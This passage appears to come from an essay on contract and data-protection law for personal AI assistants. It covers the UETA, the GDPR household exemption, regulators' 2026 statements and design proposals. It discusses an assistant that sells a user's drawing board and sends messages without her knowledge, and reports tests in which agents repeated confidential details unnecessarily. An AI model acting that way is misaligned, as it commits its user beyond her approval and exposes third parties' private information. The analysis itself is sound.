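Suppose Ines lives in Massachusetts, and her assistant decides to sell her old drawing board online. Under the state's version of the act, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two software agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions." An agent can also form a contract with a person. So if the assistant sells the board to Rosa for $150, Ines can't escape the sale just by showing that she didn't know about it.

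According to the drafters' comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The comments treat software as a tool and generally hold people responsible for what their tools do. This approach can be stricter than the law on human agents, where the agent's lack of authority may be a defense. It protects Rosa, who can't see what Ines has allowed.

However, the drafters were thinking of programs with preset rules, such as one that reorders stock when it runs low. They foresaw software that might learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt. Ines could argue that she chose neither the item nor the price, and that someone else wrote the program. Section 14 doesn't settle every dispute of this kind because it leaves the terms of the contract to other law. It would be sensible for Rosa to keep the board and for Ines to claim her loss from the assistant's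 developer, but terms like Muse's, which hold users responsible for the agent's actions, are written to prevent such claims.

Section 10 lets people cancel some deals they made by mistake. Suppose Rosa means to offer $150 but types $1,500, and Ines's assistant accepts at once. Rosa can cancel if the assistant gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake and she hasn't benefited from anything she received. She must also tell Ines promptly and either return what she received or follow Ines's reasonable instructions about it. A contract can't remove this right. The drafters wanted to encourage sellers to add a confirmation screen.

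This right protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's agent. It doesn't help Ines if her own assistant offers the board for $15. The ordinary law of mistake applies there unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error. Under that law, the outcome may depend on whether Rosa had reason to know the price was wrong. If the assistant offered a fair price but misjudged whether Ines wanted to sell, the message contains no error.

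The UETA also covers only business, commercial and governmental dealings. These include a sale between two private people on an auction site, so the keyboard sale would have been the right kind of transaction if it had happened where the act applies. A promise to attend Nadia's birthday isn't covered. Most of what a personal assistant arranges is closer to the birthday promise, and people who rely on such arrangements have little legal protection.

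### The household exemption

In the European Union, the GDPR doesn't require Ines to get Nadia's consent to keep Nadia's texts or use them to plan a dinner. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a private individual's use of personal data in a "purely personal or household activity." Recital 18, in the regulation's explanatory text, limits this to activity with no connection to professional or commercial work, and lists private correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. Using software for these tasks doesn't in itself remove the exemption.

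Ines's emails with Tom are professional, so the exemption doesn't cover them. She needs a legal ground for letting an assistant process his data, but it doesn't have to be his consent. The exemption can therefore cover some of the messages an assistant reads in a mailbox but not others.

The exemption doesn't cover the company behind the assistant, because under Recital 18 the GDPR still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. What the company owes Nadia depends on its role. A controller decides why and how to use data and must answer requests from the people concerned, while a processor only handles data on a controller's behalf. If the company only stores and searches Ines's texts for her, it may argue that it is a processor. Nadia would then struggle to find anyone who has to answer her request for a copy, because Ines, who decides how the texts are used, is exempt.

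That argument is much weaker if the developer uses the texts for its own purposes, such as improving its product. The developer then needs its own legal ground. It could claim a legitimate interest, but Nadia's interests may outweigh it. If her text counts as health data, the GDPR sets stricter conditions, such as explicit consent, which Ines can't give on her behalf.

Regulators addressed AI agents several times in 2026:

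- The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, stressed in January that organizations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy. It listed unclear roles for controllers and processors among the new risks, along with the amount of personal information that gathers in a personal assistant. In October, Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quoted the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance."
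- In February, the Spanish regulator published the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide that leaves out domestic use but notes that such use may also have compliance implications. Its advice to users came in October. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that it urged them to set clear limits, avoid permanent authorizations and review an agent's memory and history.
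- The Dutch regulator warned on February 12 against OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, which can have full access to a computer, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse*. BABL AI's *Dutch Data Protection Authority Warns OpenClaw AI Agents Pose Major Cybersecurity* adds that the regulator holds both users and developers responsible under the GDPR. This fits Ines's work for clients, but the household exemption makes it too broad for someone who uses an agent only for family matters.
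- On December 4, Ireland's regulator, which leads EU supervision of several global technology companies, issued the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). It had been in contact with those companies in recent weeks about agents and the training of AI models.

### Telling, forgetting and asking

One proposal is that an agent should always tell people they are dealing with software. If Muse had labeled its message "Yep I'm here!" as automated, the keyboard buyer might have doubted it. A label also lets Tom decide how much to confide in a reply. But it doesn't help Nadia, because the assistant read her text without contacting her. A label can also give users an excuse to disown a message, and The Tool-to-Entity Threshold warns of people saying "Oh, that was Liv, not me." A useful label would therefore show whether Ines has approved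 the message, so that Tom knows whether he can rely on it.

A second proposal is to stop assistants from storing facts about non-users. This would prevent pages like Muse's and remove much of what an agent could later leak, but it would also keep the assistant from storing Tom's phone number and the guest's nut allergy. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an AI that imitates a person from private messages. It reports that the AI's developers removed third parties' names, and that doing this can limit what such a system usefully recalls. Removing names also doesn't fully protect people, since "my sister" identifies someone to anybody who knows Ines.

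A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The assistant could store what people gave Ines for her to use, such as a phone number or an allergy, and delete it when it is no longer needed. It wouldn't store its own conclusions about their health, finances or quarrels. It would also record the setting a fact came from, so that software could keep Nadia's text out of messages to anyone else. The downside of such labels is that tying information more firmly to individuals can make those people easier to trace, as Chen and colleagues point out.

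The third proposal is to ask both sides before making a commitment. Asking everyone before reading their messages would be unworkable, since Ines may hear from 60 people in a week and each would get similar requests from other people's assistants. Chen and colleagues found no tested way to limit the burden that agents' requests put on others. But commitments are much rarer than messages, and confirming one is quick. If a confirmation takes each side 30 seconds and a wasted trip takes an hour, confirming saves time overall when more than one arrangement in 60 would otherwise fail. If Ines can't answer yet, the assistant can tell Tom, "Friday at three looks free, but Ines hasn't confirmed," so he knows not to turn down other work.

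Critics may reply that nobody applies this standard to people. Executives have long let secretaries read their mail, and couples read each other's texts. Marta, Ines's secretary in the earlier example, would see Tom's emails and remember his children's names, and nobody would ask for his consent. Software may even be better for Tom's privacy, because a secretary might gossip, while a message that only software reads may never reach another person.

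By the standard of contextual integrity, this is a good argument for Tom's emails. People who write to a business expect its staff to read what they send, and an assistant that uses his message to arrange a meeting does what he would expect of Marta. The argument is weaker for Nadia's texts, because few people expect a friend's secretary to read what they send in confidence. Marta also uses judgment about what to repeat. The agents in Guo and colleagues' test often repeated things unnecessarily, but the researchers didn't give human secretaries the same tasks, so the test doesn't show which are more discreet. And if Marta kept an hourly record of the disputes among Ines's friends and stored it on her employment agency's computers, and the agency used it to improve its service, those friends would have good reason to complain.
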